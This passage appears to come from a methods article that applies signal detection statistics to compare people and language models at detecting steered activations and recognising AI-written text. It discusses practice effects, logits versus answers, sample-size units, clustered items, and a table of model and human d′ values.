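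People also tire and improve with practice during an experiment. Diallo and colleagues' participants took 65 minutes on average and at most 156. The random order spread these effects across the conditions but did not remove them. The researchers also excluded 37 people for failing a test of emotion recognition or finishing suspiciously fast, so the remaining readers were probably better at the task than the general public.

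A model that starts each trial afresh doesn't tire or learn from earlier trials. Even if the prompt says that half of the trials contain an injection, the model can't use the other trials to adjust its cut-off. People usually get some practice first. Laubrock gave models a form of practice by putting labelled examples in the prompt. Two examples hardly helped, but 16 reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions with the chat messages. A model tested without examples may do worse than people partly because it had no practice.

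### Graded evidence behind constant answers

A model's logits can also contain evidence that is missing from its answers. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, for example, carried signs of an injection in its middle layers but almost never reported one. The problem is common in Laubrock's experiments, where models given the plain prompt gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. The hit and false-alarm rates are then both near 0% or both near 100%, so a d′ calculated from them depends mostly on the correction for extreme rates. Laubrock avoided this by using the answer probabilities instead.

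The probabilities also showed sensitivity below zero. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 for newspaper texts, so it usually gave "AI" a higher probability for human texts than for AI texts. A bias towards one answer can't produce that result, because it would shift the probabilities for all the texts in the same direction.

People have no logits to read, but they can rate their confidence. Comparing a model's logits with people's yes/no answers would give the model an unfair advantage, because the logits contain much more information per trial.

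### Trials, items and observers

An experiment has three different sample sizes, and each supports a different generalisation:

| Unit | Supports conclusions about | Diallo and colleagues | Cacioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | The same observers and items | 9,120 readings | 168,000 answers |
| Items | New prompts or questions | 19 prompts | 8,000 questions |
| Observers | Other people or models | 190 people | 3 models |

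The study with people has many observers but few prompts. Each combination of emotion and strength has only 19 texts, one per prompt. With other prompts, the decline in comprehensibility above λ = 0.15 might begin at a different λ, and adding more readers would not show whether it does.

Cacioli's study has the opposite problem, because it tested only three models. The base model's sensitivity at temperature 1 was 1.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.38 to 1.51, but that interval applies only to this one model. If we treat the three models as a random sample, their average sensitivity is 1.60 (from values of 1.39, 1.97 and 1.45), with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.4. A thousand more trials on each model would hardly narrow this interval, and it is already too narrow because two of the three are versions of the same Llama model.

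The p-value for Laubrock's finding that post-training lowered d′ depends on what counts as one observation. Treating each of the six model families as one observation gives an average change of −0.34 (p = 0.012). A statistical model of all 18 comparisons, three for each family, gives an average change of −0.33 (p = 0.003), but Laubrock considers that test too lenient because there are so few families.

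Related items need the same care. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, so the confidence intervals come from resampling whole articles and the AI texts based on them. If n items come in groups of m and items in the same group correlate at ρ, they are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent items. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, the 103 segments would be worth about 35. The same applies to injection experiments that test one concept at many layers, or paraphrase one prompt many times.

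Averaging over readers with different thresholds flattens a psychometric curve, just as averaging over concepts does. Researchers can instead fit a curve for each person and report how the thresholds vary, but each person must then judge many texts at each strength. Diallo and colleagues' participants saw only one text for each emotion at each strength above zero.

### People and models on the same texts

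Laubrock's chat messages allow a rough comparison between people and models. Nobody had steered the models that wrote the AI messages, so the task was to recognise AI writing rather than detect an intervention. People in a separate experiment reached an AUC of 0.82. In pilot work, four commercial models judged the messages with five versions of the prompt and rated their confidence. The table converts each AUC to d′.

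| Observer | AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 to 0.73 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 to 0.34 | −1.2 to −0.6 |

No model labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, whatever the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of the messages, and it labelled at most 14% of its own as AI. Judging by these answers alone, all four models seem almost unable to do the task. But with the best prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than people when scored by its confidence ratings, though it did worse than them with the weakest prompt.

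The comparison between people and models could be biased in either direction. Choosing the best of five prompts after seeing the results inflates the model's score, and averaging several readers' ratings of each message would inflate the human score. A fairer test would fix the prompt in advance, give people and models the same practice examples, collect confidence ratings from both, and calculate d′ separately for each person and each model.
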